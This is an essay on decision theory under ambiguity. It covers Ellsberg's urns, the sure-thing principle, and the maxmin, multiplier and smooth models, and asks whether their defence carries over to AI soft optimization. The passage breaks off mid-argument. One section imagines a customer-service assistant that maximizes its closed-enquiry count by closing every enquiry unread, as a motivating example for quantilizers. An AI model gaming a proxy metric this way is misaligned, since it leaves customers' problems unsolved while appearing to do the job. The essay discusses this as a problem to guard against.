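# Is Ambiguity Aversion Rational, and Does Its Defence Extend to AI Agents That Do Not Fully Maximize?

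## Ellsberg's urns and the rule their bettors break

Ambiguity aversion is the preference for bets with known odds over bets with unknown odds. Many people have this preference, and economists and philosophers dispute whether it is a reasonable response to limited evidence or a mistake that leads to inconsistent and exploitable choices. The dispute goes back to two thought experiments in Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 paper *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*.

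One of Ellsberg's examples uses two urns. The unknown urn holds 100 balls, each red or black, but the bettor has no information about the ratio, so there may be anywhere from 0 to 100 red balls. The known urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, which the bettor has confirmed. A bet on a colour pays $100 if a ball of that colour is drawn from the urn being bet on, and nothing otherwise.

Most people do not care which colour they bet on in either urn. But when Ellsberg asked them to choose between red from the known urn and red from the unknown urn, the majority chose the known urn, and they did so again for black. A small minority preferred the unknown urn both times, and some people were indifferent throughout.

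No assignment of probabilities fits these choices. If people bet on red from the known urn because red seems more likely there, then for them P(red, known urn) > P(red, unknown urn). By the same reasoning, P(black, known urn) > P(black, unknown urn). In each urn the probabilities of red and black add up to 1, so adding the two inequalities gives 1 > 1, which is a contradiction.

Ellsberg collected these answers informally, from people he happened to ask, so his proportions are weak statistical evidence. But he could point to a nearly identical experiment by John Chipman that gave the same result, and *Decision under Uncertainty* (Hill 2018), a survey of the field, reports that later experiments confirmed the tendency. The tendency is also more than a way of breaking ties, since Ellsberg found that many people still bet on red from the known urn when it held only 49 red balls to 51 black.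 He also imagined letting the bettor draw a small sample from the unknown urn, say two red balls and two black. People then became somewhat less reluctant to bet on that urn, but they would still pay much less to draw from it than from the known one.

### The three-colour urn

Ellsberg's other experiment needs a single urn. It contains 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball at random, and there are four possible bets, with these prizes:

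| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60 balls) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Red-or-yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Black-or-yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

People very often choose the bet on red over the bet on black, and the same people very often choose black-or-yellow over red-or-yellow. In both cases they choose the bet with known odds, which are 30 in 90 for red and 60 in 90 for black-or-yellow.

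These choices conflict with the theory of rational choice that the statistician Leonard Savage (1972) set out in *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954. For Savage, a *state* is a description of the world that includes everything relevant to the decision, an *event* is a set of states, and an *act* is a function that assigns a consequence to each state. In his example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. The states are "good" and "rotten". The acts are breaking the sixth egg into the bowl, breaking it into a saucer to inspect it, and throwing it away. Breaking it into the bowl gives a six-egg omelet if the egg is good and no omelet if it is rotten. Using the saucer leaves a saucer to wash either way. In the three-colour urn, the states are the three colours the ball might have, the acts are the four bets, and the consequences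 are $100 and $0.

Two further quantities turn this description into a rule of choice. The *utility* u of a consequence is a number that measures how much the person values it. A *prior* p is a probability distribution over the states, which the person holds before any new evidence comes in. The *expected utility* of an act f is then

EU(f) = Σ p(s) × u(f(s)),

where the sum runs over all the states s. It is the average utility of the act, with each state counting in proportion to its probability. The *expected-utility rule* is to choose the act for which this average is highest. A *Bayesian*, in the sense that matters here, is someone who holds that a rational agent has a single prior, updates it by Bayes' rule when evidence arrives, and follows the expected-utility rule.

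Savage did not simply assume that people have priors. He proved that anyone whose preferences among acts satisfy a short list of axioms will choose as though following the expected-utility rule with one particular prior. An observer could therefore work out the prior from the person's bets: if someone would rather stake a prize on rain than on sunshine, rain is the likelier event for that person. Ellsberg's bettors are people for whom this procedure breaks down. To see it line by line, let $100 have utility 1 and $0 utility 0, so that the expected utility of each bet is just its probability of winning:

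1. EU(red) = p(red), and EU(black) = p(black).
2. EU(red-or-yellow) = p(red) + p(yellow), and EU(black-or-yellow) = p(black) + p(yellow).
3. Someone who follows the rule and prefers red to black must have p(red) > p(black).
4. Someone who follows the rule and prefers black-or-yellow to red-or-yellow must have p(black) + p(yellow) > p(red) + p(yellow).
5. Subtracting p(yellow) from both sides of line 4 leaves p(black) > p(red), which contradicts line 3.

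The argument does not depend on the number of balls, so no guess about the contents of the urn will reconcile the bettors' choices with expected utility. Suppose a bettor suspects that black balls are scarce and puts the probabilities of red, black and yellow at 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2. Red then has a better chance of winning than black (1/3 to 1/6), but red-or-yellow also has a better chance than black-or-yellow (5/6 to 2/3). If the bettor suspects that black balls are plentiful, both comparisons reverse. If each colour has a probability of 1/3, the bets in each pair are tied. Changing the utilities does not reconcile the choices either, if the bettor prefers $100 to nothing, because every bet has the same two prizes and the one with the higher chance of $100 always has the higher expected utility.

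### The sure-thing principle

Savage's theorem guarantees a prior to anyone who satisfies his axioms, so people who make the common choices must be breaking at least one of them. They break the *sure-thing principle*, under which a result that two acts share on some event should not affect which act is preferred. If the ball is yellow, the bets on red and on black both pay $0, and the bets on red-or-yellow and black-or-yellow both pay $100. Without the yellow column, the bottom two rows of the payoff table are the same as the top two. So anyone who prefers red to black should also prefer red-or-yellow to black-or-yellow, but the common choices are red and black-or-yellow.

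Savage introduced the idea with a story. A businessman is thinking of buying a piece of property and believes that the outcome of the next presidential election matters to its value. He decides that he would buy if he knew the Republican candidate would win, and that he would also buy if he knew the Democrat would win. So he buys, without knowing who will win. Savage thought people accepted this principle more readily than any other principle of decision outside logic, except possibly the assumption that people can rank their options consistently.

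Savage's second postulate, P2, is the formal statement about identical columns, and Liu shows in *The sure-thing principle and P2* that it is strictly stronger than the informal idea behind it. To get from the businessman to P2, Savage also assumes that once a person knows an event has occurred, their choice between two acts cannot depend on what those acts would have paid had it not occurred. He treated this assumption as part of any reasonable reading of the idea. But a bettor at the urn who hears that the ball is not yellow might choose between red and black differently depending on whether yellow would have paid $0 or $100. That bettor can accept the businessman's reasoning and still reject P2.

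The two-urn choices also violate the sure-thing principle. Hill uses one state for each pair of colours that could be drawn from the two urns. The bet on red from the known urn and the bet on red from the unknown urn differ only in the states where the two balls have different colours. If both balls are red, both bets win, and if both are black, both lose. If we swap those shared results, so that both bets lose when both balls are red and win when both are black, the bet on red from the known urn becomes a bet on black from the unknown urn, and the bet on red from the unknown urn becomes a bet on black from the known one. By the sure-thing principle, a person who prefers red from the known urn should therefore prefer black from the unknown urn, but most people prefer the known urn for both colours.

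### Risk, ambiguity and how much one knows

Bettors on Ellsberg's urns, unlike those in an ordinary gamble, do not know all the probabilities. *Risk* is uncertainty whose probabilities are known, as with a fair die or the known urn. *Ambiguity* is uncertainty whose probabilities are unknown or only partly known. The three-colour urn contains both, since the chance of red is 1/3 but the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 2/3. *Ambiguity aversion* is a preference for betting on less ambiguous events that holds both when betting for an event and when betting against it.

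The second half of that definition separates ambiguity aversion from suspicion of the experimenter. Someone who thinks the experimenter has put few black balls in the urn will bet on red over black, as most people do, but should also be glad to bet on red-or-yellow, which is a bet against black. The ambiguity-averse bettor avoids both the bet on black and the bet against it, choosing red and then black-or-yellow, which is a bet against red, because only the odds on red are known.

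Risk aversion is different from ambiguity aversion. A risk-averse person would take a sure $50 over a coin toss for $100, even though the odds of the toss are known. The expected-utility rule allows this if the person's utility function makes $50 worth more than half as much as $100. The shape of the utility function cannot affect the choice among the urn bets, because they all have the same two prizes. A person can be risk-averse without being ambiguity-averse, or the reverse.

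The economist Keynes, in *The Collected Writings of John Maynard Keynes*, distinguished the probability of a conclusion from the weight of the argument for it, meaning how much evidence the argument rests on. New evidence may raise or lower the probability, but it always adds weight. In a 1921 passage that Hill quotes, Keynes illustrated this with a pair of urns much like Ellsberg's. The chance of drawing a white ball is one half from either urn, but the argument for that figure has more weight when one knows the urn's contents. In the same year Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, called measurable uncertainty "risk" and reserved "uncertainty" for the unmeasurable kind, which is why many economists still say "uncertainty aversion" where others say "ambiguity aversion". Knight had also considered the urns, as Ellsberg discovered late in his work, and had concluded that someone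 who did not know the proportions would in practice have to act as if the chances were equal.

Ellsberg turned the distinction into choices that people could make and an observer could check. Without such choices, a Bayesian could grant that some probabilities feel shakier than others and reply that the feeling makes no difference to what anyone does. He described ambiguity as a matter of the amount, type, reliability and "unanimity" of the information, and so of the confidence one can place in any estimate drawn from it. He expected to find it in the results of research and development, the performance of a new president or the tactics of an unfamiliar opponent. Ambiguity falls short of complete ignorance. In the three-colour urn, the bettor can rule out every prior that does not give red a probability of 1/3, but a range of priors remains. Rules for complete ignorance look only at the best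 and worst prize of each act, so they would leave the bettor indifferent among all four bets, since the worst prize is always $0 and the best always $100. The maxmin rule, which compares the lowest expected utility of each bet over the remaining priors, does produce the common choices.

Ellsberg was equally interested in what people did after he showed them the conflict between the axioms and the common choices. Gérard Debreu and Paul Samuelson kept to the axioms. Howard Raiffa tended to violate them and felt guilty about it, while Jacob Marschak violated them cheerfully. Even Savage, when Ellsberg last tested him, reconsidered his choices in light of the axioms and still wished to stand by them. Savage had offered the axioms mainly as a standard by which people could police their own decisions, so it matters that some informed people saw the conflict and kept their preferences. This does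 not settle who was right, and Ellsberg did not claim that it did. He said only that the violators, himself included, could not be summarily dismissed as irrational.

Ambiguity aversion is not universal. A minority of Ellsberg's respondents preferred the unknown urn, and Hill notes that people tend to bet on the unknown urn when the balls may have any of ten colours instead of two. Ambiguity aversion is therefore one common attitude to unknown odds, and a defence of it has to rest on more than the fact that it is common.

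### Holding back from an uncertain objective

Ellsberg noticed that giving extra weight to the worst estimate one finds reasonable favours familiar courses of action, whose odds people know from experience, over innovations whose consequences are hard to judge. This can happen even when the familiar course carries a high risk. A similar preference for the familiar appears in proposals for AI systems when designers score the systems' actions on an objective that may not be the one they care about.

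The *true objective* is what the designers want, and the *proxy objective* is the imperfect stand-in they give the system. Suppose a shop uses an automated assistant to answer customers' emails and scores it on how many enquiries it closes per hour. The shop wants its customers' problems solved. Among ordinary ways of answering email, the two objectives mostly go together, because an assistant that solves problems quickly also closes more enquiries. But the surest way to get the highest count is to close every enquiry unread, which leaves the customers' problems unsolved.

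*Full maximization* means always taking the action that scores highest on the proxy objective, and in the shop it produces that result. *Soft optimization* means favouring actions that score well on the proxy while staying close to a *base distribution* of actions that the designers believe to be tolerably safe, such as the replies that human staff usually write. For example, the assistant might be a quantilizer, which would pick at random from the fastest-closing tenth of those replies. It would close fewer enquiries than a full maximizer, but it would seldom close one unread, because staff hardly ever do.

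The assistant resembles the bettor in that each gives something up because of what it does not know. The bettor does not know the mix of black and yellow balls, and by drawing from an urn with 49 red balls gives up a little, on an even-handed estimate, in return for known odds. The assistant does not know how far the count of closed enquiries can be trusted as a guide to what the shop wants, and as a soft optimizer it gives up some of its score in case the score is misleading. But the bettor is unsure about a fact, the colour of a ball, and has no doubt that $100 is better than nothing, whereas the assistant is unsure which results are good. Staying close to what people usually do also does not seem to be the same as comparing worst cases.

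If it can be reasonable to avoid unknown odds, can it be reasonable for the same reasons not to maximize an uncertain objective? The answer is yes only if some defence of ambiguity aversion survives the Bayesian's objections and depends on something the bettor and the soft optimizer have in common.

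## Maxmin, penalized and smooth models of choice under ambiguity

No single prior fits the common choices at the three-colour urn, so anyone who defends those choices needs a different rule for rating acts. Economists have developed several such rules since the 1980s. Each rates an act by combining its expected utilities under a range of candidate priors. The rules combine them in different ways, so an objection to one may not apply to another.

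To compare the rules on the urn, suppose that the utility of a prize is its value in dollars, so that $100 has utility 100. Let b be the unknown chance of black, between 0 and 2/3, so that the chance of yellow is 2/3 − b. The expected utilities of the four bets are then:

- red: 33.3, whatever b is;
- black: 100 × b, which lies between 0 and 66.7;
- red-or-yellow: 100 × (1 − b), which lies between 33.3 and 100;
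- black-or-yellow: 66.7, whatever b is.

### The maxmin rule

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, derived the maxmin rule from axioms in a working paper that they published in 1989. They suggest that Ellsberg's bettors know too little about the unknown urn to form one prior. The bettors instead consider a whole set C of priors possible, and rate each bet by the lowest expected utility that any prior in the set gives it:

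V(f) = min over p in C of Σ p(s) × u(f(s)).

If C contains every prior that fits the description of the three-colour urn, the maxmin ratings are 33.3 for red, 0 for black, 33.3 for red-or-yellow and 66.7 for black-or-yellow. A maxmin bettor therefore makes the common choices. The worst case for black is an urn with no black balls, and the worst case for red-or-yellow is an urn with 60 black balls. Because the worst prior changes from bet to bet, no single prior could reproduce these ratings.

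Gilboa and Schmeidler state their axioms in a set-up due to Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann, in which the consequence of an act in a given state can be a lottery with known odds. Two acts can then be *mixed*. The half-and-half mixture of f and g gives, in each state, an even chance of f's consequence and an even chance of g's, as if a fair coin were tossed to choose between the two acts. The *independence axiom*, which takes the place of the sure-thing principle here, requires that a person prefer f to g exactly when they prefer a mixture of f with any third act h to a mixture of g with h in the same proportions.

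An ambiguity-averse person has a reason to violate the Independence axiom, because mixing can be a form of hedging. The bets on black and on yellow each have a maxmin rating of 0. A half-and-half mixture of the two wins with probability 1/3 whatever the composition, because fewer black balls mean more yellow ones, so its rating is 33.3. The bettor is indifferent between black and yellow, so Independence requires the bettor to stay indifferent when each is mixed half and half with yellow. But the first mixture is the hedge, with a rating of 33.3, and the second is simply the bet on yellow, with a rating of 0.

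Gilboa and Schmeidler replace independence with two weaker requirements. *Certainty-independence* keeps the axiom only for mixtures with a constant act, which gives the same consequence in every state and so cannot hedge anything. If a bettor who prefers red to black mixes each bet half and half with a sure $50, the ratings become 41.7 and 25, so red still ranks higher. They also think this version is easier to accept, because people can picture a mixture with a constant act more easily than one with an arbitrary act. *Uncertainty aversion* requires that if a person is indifferent between two acts, a mixture of them is at least as good as either.

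The remaining axioms are standard and require that the person can rank all acts consistently, that small changes in the odds do not cause jumps in preference, and that an act at least as good as another in every state is at least as good overall. Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that preferences satisfy all the axioms exactly when they follow the maxmin rule for some utility function and some closed, convex set of priors. The set is unique unless the person is indifferent among all acts.

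The proof goes roughly as follows. Certainty-independence implies that an act's rating scales and shifts with its utilities. For example, doubling every utility doubles the rating, and adding 10 to every utility adds 10 to the rating. Uncertainty aversion implies that if two acts' utilities are added state by state, the resulting act's rating is at least the sum of the two ratings. A standard theorem about convex sets then yields, for each act, a prior under which that act's expected utility equals its rating and every other act's expected utility is at least its own rating. Each act's rating is therefore its lowest expected utility over the set of these priors.

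So a person can be averse to ambiguity and still have a complete, transitive ranking of acts that never ranks an act above one that is better in every state. This answers the objection that people who make the common choices are merely confused. It does not show that a reasonable person may give up independence, because the theorem only describes what follows for someone who does.

With the widest possible set of priors, the maxmin rule also has odd consequences. It rates red and red-or-yellow equally at 33.3, although red-or-yellow wins whenever red does and also wins on yellow. It rates the bet on black at 0, the same as no bet. Both oddities disappear if the bettor considers a narrower set of priors. Someone who thinks there are between 15 and 45 black balls rates black at 16.7 and red-or-yellow at 50, and still makes the common choices.

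### Penalties for distance from a best guess

Under the maxmin rule, every prior in the set counts equally and every prior outside it counts for nothing. Someone who thinks 30 black balls likely, 10 unlikely and 1 far-fetched has to put a sharp boundary somewhere. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, replaced the boundary with a sliding penalty. Their *variational* rule is

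V(f) = min over all p of [ Σ p(s) × u(f(s)) + c(p) ],

where c(p) is zero for at least one prior and grows for priors that the person takes less seriously. A far-fetched prior may give an act a terrible expected utility, but its penalty is so large that it does not set the minimum. The maxmin rule is the special case in which the penalty is zero inside the set and infinite outside it, as Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho (2025), in *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory*, point out.

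The best-known variational rule comes from the macroeconomists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent, who wanted to model people who have a best guess about how the economy works but do not fully trust it. Strzalecki (2008), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, later found the axioms behind it. In this *multiplier* rule the best guess is a reference prior q, and the penalty is proportional to the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of p from q:

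c(p) = θ × KL(p‖q), where KL(p‖q) = Σ p(s) × log(p(s)/q(s)).

The KL divergence is zero when p equals q and grows as p moves away from q. Economists often explain the rule as a game against an imaginary opponent called nature. The person picks an act, and nature then picks the prior that does the most harm, subject to a penalty for moving away from q. The number θ sets the size of the penalty. If θ is very high, nature stays at q and the person follows the expected-utility rule. If θ is low, the person trusts the best guess very little. In soft optimization, a similar penalty applies to the agent's own choice of actions. Hansen and Sargent also study a maxmin version, in which nature may choose any prior within a fixed KL distance of q without penalty.

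The minimum in the multiplier rule has an exact solution:

V(f) = −θ × log( Σ q(s) × exp(−u(f(s))/θ) ).

Strzalecki shows how the rule produces Ellsberg's choices with two urns. The known urn is a lottery whose odds nature cannot change, so a $100 bet on red has a value of 50. For the unknown urn, let q put equal chances on red and black, and let θ be 100. A $100 bet on either color then has a value of −100 × log(½ × e^(−1) + ½) = 38.0. Ambiguity lowers the bet's value by 12 for this bettor, and an experimenter who observed this gap could calculate θ from it.

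Maxmin and multiplier bettors differ in how they react to the size of the stakes. Suppose the known urn holds only 49 red balls. The multiplier bettor with θ = 100 prefers it to the unknown urn for a $100 prize (49 to 38.0), but not for a $1 prize (0.49 to 0.499). Certainty-independence rules out this reversal, because cutting the prize from $100 to $1 has the same effect on utility as mixing each bet with a sure $0, with a 1 in 100 weight on the bet. Variational preferences satisfy only a weaker axiom. If a person mixes two acts with the same constant act, changing the constant cannot reverse the preference while the weights stay fixed, but changing the weights can. *Beyond Uncertainty Aversion* (Hill, 2021) also pairs full certainty-independence with the maxmin rule and the weak version with variational preferences. The weak version seems reasonable if one thinks that people worry more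 about unknown odds when they have more to lose.

On the three-colour urn, the model's predictions depend on where the penalty applies. Suppose that q gives each colour a chance of 1/3 and that nature may change the chances of all three. Making red scarce then incurs the same penalty as making black scarce, so the bets on red and black tie, and the other two bets tie as well. Strzalecki gives the general reason, which is that the exact solution above ranks acts by the average, under the single prior q, of a concave function of utility. In Savage's original setting, an observer therefore could not tell a multiplier bettor from an ordinary expected-utility maximizer who is more averse to risk.

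The model again predicts the common choices if nature can change only the composition of the urn, the part that is really unknown. Suppose the bettor thinks the urn holds either 0 or 60 black balls and begins with a weight of ½ on each. For the bet on black with θ = 100, nature raises the weight on the urn without black balls from 0.50 to 0.66. This lowers the expected utility from 33.3 to 22.6, and adding the penalty of 5.3 for changing the weights gives the bet a value of 27.9. The same calculation gives red-or-yellow a value of 61.2. Red and black-or-yellow stay at 33.3 and 66.7, since their odds are the same in both urns.

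### The smooth model

This last version of the multiplier rule takes the expected utility of a bet in each possible urn, transforms it with a concave function, and averages the results. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, built a general rule on this idea:

V(f) = Σ μ(p) × φ( Σ p(s) × u(f(s)) ).

The inner sum is the act's expected utility under one candidate prior p. The function φ transforms it, and the outer sum averages the result over the candidates, weighting each by μ, how likely the person thinks that candidate is to be the right one.

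Take the two equally likely compositions from before and let φ be the square root. The ratings are

- red: √33.3 = 5.77;
- black: ½ × √0 + ½ × √66.7 = 4.08;
- red-or-yellow: ½ × √100 + ½ × √33.3 = 7.89;
- black-or-yellow: √66.7 = 8.16.

These ratings also produce the common choices. A concave function rises more and more slowly, so an expected utility that might be 0 or 66.7 is worth less than a certain 33.3. The expected-utility rule accounts for risk aversion in the same way, but here the concave function applies to uncertainty about the odds rather than to the prizes. If φ is a straight line, the bettor cares only about the average of the candidate priors. That average gives each colour a 1/3 chance, so both pairs of bets tie.

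Square-root ratings are hard to compare with the others. Squaring them gives the expected utility with known odds that the bettor would find equally good, which puts all the rules on one scale:

| Bet | Expected utility with 0 black balls | Expected utility with 60 black balls | Maxmin | Multiplier on compositions, θ = 100 | Smooth, square root | Smooth, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 5.77 | 33.3 |
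| Black | 0 | 66.7 | 0 | 27.9 | 4.08 | 16.7 |
| Red-or-yellow | 100 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 61.2 | 7.89 | 62.2 |
| Black-or-yellow | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 8.16 | 66.7 |

Klibanoff and colleagues derive the smooth model from preferences over ordinary acts, lotteries with known odds, and bets on which prior is right. For example, a manager who hears different estimates of a venture's chances from several experts could make the last kind of bet by betting on which expert will prove to be the best informed. The axioms require the person to follow the expected-utility rule for both lotteries and bets on the right prior, but allow a different attitude to risk for each. A further axiom requires the person to treat an ordinary act as a bet on the right prior that pays, under each prior, the sure sum that the act would be worth if that prior were known to be right.

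In this model, a person is ambiguity-averse exactly when they are more cautious about which prior is right than about lotteries with known odds. Klibanoff and colleagues give the example of a manager whose best guess is a 20% chance that one expert is the best informed. The manager knows less than someone facing an official 20% lottery, so may want to be more careful. For an ambiguity-averse person, the sure-thing principle fails, but only when they are unsure which prior is right. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, reached the same formula without using preferences over bets on priors. They considered people who believe enough data would reveal the true probabilities, and their main axiom weakens both the sure-thing principle and the independence axiom.

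The multiplier rule on compositions is the smooth model with φ(x) = −exp(−x/θ), and the maxmin rule is its limit as ambiguity aversion grows without bound. As θ falls from 100 to 10 to 1, the value of the bet on black falls from 27.9 to 6.9 to 0.7, and the value of the bet on red-or-yellow falls from 61.2 to 40.3 to 34.0. The maxmin values of the two bets are 0 and 33.3.

### Small stakes

The difference between the maxmin rule and the smooth model is clearest when little is at stake. A maxmin bettor who allows for every composition of the urn will pay nothing for a ticket that pays $1 if the ball is black, since there may be no black balls, and will not issue one for less than 67 cents, since there may be 60. At any price in between, the bettor neither buys nor sells, and the same holds in proportion however small the prize. In a graph of the combinations of prizes that the bettor finds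 equally good, the curves have a kink where the bettor holds no bet. The smooth model's curves have no kink, so if the average chance of black is 1/3, a smooth bettor will buy a small enough ticket at any price below 33.3 cents per dollar of prize and issue one at any price above it.

A short calculation shows why. Let X be the expected utility of an act under the right prior. The bettor does not know which prior is right, so X is uncertain, with mean m and variance σ² under the weights μ. Let K be the sure expected utility that the bettor finds as good as the act, so φ(K) is the average of φ(X) under μ.

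1. If X is never far from m, then φ(X) ≈ φ(m) + φ′(m)(X − m) + ½φ″(m)(X − m)².
2. Averaging over the candidate priors makes the middle term vanish, because the average of X − m is zero. So φ(K) ≈ φ(m) + ½φ″(m)σ².
3. K is also close to m, so φ(K) ≈ φ(m) + φ′(m)(K − m).
4. Setting the two expressions equal gives K ≈ m − ½Aσ², where A = −φ″(m)/φ′(m).

So for small stakes, the smooth bettor takes the average expected utility and subtracts a penalty for how much expected utility varies between priors. The number A measures aversion to ambiguity, and for φ(x) = −exp(−x/θ) it equals 1/θ whatever the mean. The penalty depends on the variance of expected utility across priors, not the variance of the prizes. The bet on red may pay $100 or nothing, but its expected utility is 33.3 under every candidate prior, so its penalty is zero.

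If the prize is ten times smaller, the mean is ten times smaller but the variance is a hundred times smaller, so the penalty shrinks faster than the mean. For the bet on black with θ = 100 and a $10 prize, the mean is 3.33 and the variance is 11.1, so the approximation gives 3.28, which matches the exact value to two decimal places. For a $100 prize it gives 27.8, and the exact value is 27.9. For a $1,000 prize it breaks down and gives −222, although the bet cannot lose money and its exact value is 69.2. Under the maxmin rule, the gap between the average and the worst case shrinks only in proportion to the prize, so ambiguity matters as much, relative to the prize, in a $1 bet as in a $1,000 bet.

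Neither behaviour is obviously more reasonable. Refusing to bet even a cent at any price between 0 and 67 cents seems excessive when the bettor has some idea of which compositions are likelier. But a smooth bettor needs definite weights over the compositions to compute an average, and someone with no idea which are likelier can hardly be blamed for lacking them.

### Whether a set of priors is a belief or a measure of caution

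Hill discusses a common objection to the maxmin rule, that it seems too cautious. A bettor who knows nothing about the unknown urn and puts every composition into the set would rather bet on black from an urn known to hold one black ball and 99 white ones than from the unknown urn. The objection depends on two assumptions: that the set describes the bettor's beliefs, and that those beliefs should match the available information exactly. Hill points out that Bayesians' beliefs do not match the information exactly either, since Bayesians must choose a precise prior even when the information is vague. A maxmin bettor can likewise leave the most lopsided urns out of the set.

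But someone might use the narrower set either because they believe lopsided urns are unlikely or because they think any urn is possible but are less troubled by the unknown. The maxmin rule does not distinguish these reasons. According to a theorem that Hill reports, if two maxmin bettors have the same utility function, the first is more averse to ambiguity than the second exactly when the first's set of priors contains the second's. So a larger set may reflect less information, more caution, or some of each.

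Klibanoff and colleagues consider this a serious defect for economics. Suppose an employer and a worker have the same information about how effort affects output, and an economist wants to know how their contract would change if the worker became more averse to ambiguity. Under the maxmin rule, the natural way to make the worker more cautious is to enlarge the worker's set of priors, but this may also change the worker's information. If the economist instead insists that the set contains only beliefs, everyone in the model has the same extreme attitude and looks only at the worst case. Hill raises a similar problem for public decisions. On climate policy, scientists are supposed to supply the facts and the public the values, which is impossible if the scientists' set of priors already contains a judgement about how cautious to be. Mixing beliefs with caution also complicates learning, since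 evidence ought to change beliefs but has no obvious bearing on caution.

One repair is to let the bettor also give some weight to the best case. The α-maxmin rule rates an act at α times its lowest expected utility plus (1 − α) times its highest. With all compositions possible and α = ¾, black is worth ¼ × 66.7 = 16.7 and red-or-yellow is worth ¾ × 33.3 + ¼ × 100 = 50. An ordinary maxmin bettor who thinks there are between 15 and 45 black balls gives the same ratings, and the two bettors will agree on every bet on this urn. An observer therefore cannot tell from their choices whether a bettor has a wide range of beliefs and moderate caution or a narrow range and complete caution.

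In *Beyond Uncertainty Aversion*, Hill separates them by comparing the bets with lotteries whose odds are stated only as a range. For example, a person might be told only that an urn of 100 red and blue balls has at least 25 of each, so the chance of red is between 25% and 75%. The experimenter looks for a range that makes the person indifferent between the lottery and the bet on an event, and also between the opposite lottery and the bet against the event. For a bet on black, the matching range is 0 to 2/3 for the α-maxmin bettor and 1/6 to 1/2 for the ordinary maxmin bettor. The method depends on people taking the stated range at face value. If someone hears "between 25% and 75%" but privately thinks "probably about half", the original problem returns.

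The smooth model is meant to avoid this difficulty by representing beliefs with the weights μ and attitude to ambiguity with φ. An economist can keep μ fixed and make φ more concave, which answers the question about the worker's contract. But the model treats people as Bayesians about the priors. Someone who cannot put a number on the chance of black must still put one on the chance of each composition, and it is not obvious why that should be easier. Larry Epstein argued in 2010 that Ellsberg-style thought experiments create a paradox for the model. The reply, *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, contends that the model handles these examples naturally and still separates ambiguity from attitude. Even if that is right, the separation works only for people who have weights over the priors.

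### Models that may all be wrong

Under all these rules, the bettor assumes that one of the candidate priors is right, but whoever drew up the candidates may have missed something. In the urn example, every prior gives red a chance of 1/3, which assumes the urn is well mixed. If the red balls went in first and nobody mixed them in, the true chance may be lower.

Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen, Maccheroni and Marinacci, in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, propose a criterion for this kind of doubt. A set Q holds the person's models, and nature may choose any prior at all, but pays a charge that depends on its distance from the nearest model. With the KL divergence as the distance, the criterion is

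V(f) = min over all p of [ Σ p(s) × u(f(s)) + λ × min over q in Q of KL(p‖q) ].

It combines two earlier rules. If λ is infinite, nature must stay within Q, which gives the maxmin rule. If Q contains a single model, the criterion is the multiplier rule. The criterion therefore allows for a person who is unsure which model is right and also suspects that none of them is. *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments* (Hansen and Miao, 2018) applies the same two concerns to decisions that unfold over time.

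On the three-colour urn, let Q contain every prior that gives red a chance of 1/3, and let λ be 100. Black is still worth 0. Red and red-or-yellow fall from their maxmin values of 33.3 to 23.7, and black-or-yellow falls from 66.7 to 54.7. The bettor still makes the common choices, but the bets with known odds are now also worth less, because the bettor no longer fully trusts those odds. Most real decisions are closer to this case than to the original urn, since people outside a laboratory rarely know the exact odds.

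### Attitudes to known odds

The maxmin, variational and smooth rules all reduce to expected utility when an act's odds are known and the person trusts them. This is a weakness if the aim is to describe behaviour, since people also depart from expected utility when they know all the odds. In the Allais paradox, many people pay a large premium to turn a very likely prize into a certain one, which expected utility cannot explain. Laeven and Stadje (2026), in *A Rank-Dependent Theory for Decision under Risk and Ambiguity*, extend the maxmin and variational rules to people who also distort known probabilities. They also replace the taste for mixing with a taste for diversification. Instead of tossing a coin to choose between a bet on black and a bet on yellow, the bettor can hedge against the unknown composition by putting half of the stake on each, which pays $50 if the ball is either colour.

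The rules above evaluate an act under each prior and then aggregate the results. A bettor on a 90-ball urn would have to evaluate the bet on black 61 times, once for each possible number of black balls. Van Oosten and Wang (2025), in *Aggregate then evaluate*, question this order and propose that the bettor could instead settle on a single figure for the chance of winning, adjusted for ambiguity, and then evaluate the bet at those odds. These figures need not add up like probabilities. In their example, blue and yellow balls make up 60 of the 90, but an ambiguity-averse person might act on a chance of 0.25 for blue and 0.28 for yellow, which sum to less than the 2/3 chance of drawing one or the other.

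Their example also shows how attitudes to risk and to ambiguity interact. A bet on blue pays $6, a bet on yellow $5 and a bet on red $4, and a fourth option pays a sure $1. With the figures above, someone who cares only about the average payoff ranks them blue, yellow, red and then the sure dollar. Someone with the same figures whose utility is the square root of the payoff ranks them in the opposite order. So a person who dislikes risk can seem to be avoiding ambiguity, unless the bets have equal prizes, as Ellsberg's did.

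Van Oosten and Wang prove that axioms on preferences imply a version of their rule in which a person's *matching probabilities* fully capture their attitude to ambiguity. The matching probability of an event is the known chance of a prize that the person finds exactly as good as a bet on the event for the same prize. Matching probabilities make ambiguity attitude easy to measure, but the matching probability of 0.25 for blue could reflect either a belief that blue balls are scarce or a dislike of unknown odds. To distinguish the two, we also need the matching probability of the bet against blue, which is 0.75 if the person only thinks blue is scarce and lower if they are ambiguity-averse.

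## Whether reason requires the sure-thing principle

A Bayesian can accept the theorems behind the maxmin, variational and smooth rules and still think the common choices are a mistake. The simplest case is a single bet in which no new information arrives.

### Why common payoffs seem irrelevant

Applied to the three-colour urn, the Bayesian argument runs as follows:

1. The ball is either yellow or not yellow.
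2. If it is yellow, the bets on red and on black pay the same, so yellow gives the bettor no reason to prefer one to the other.
3. A bettor who prefers red to black must therefore do so because of what the two bets pay if the ball is not yellow.
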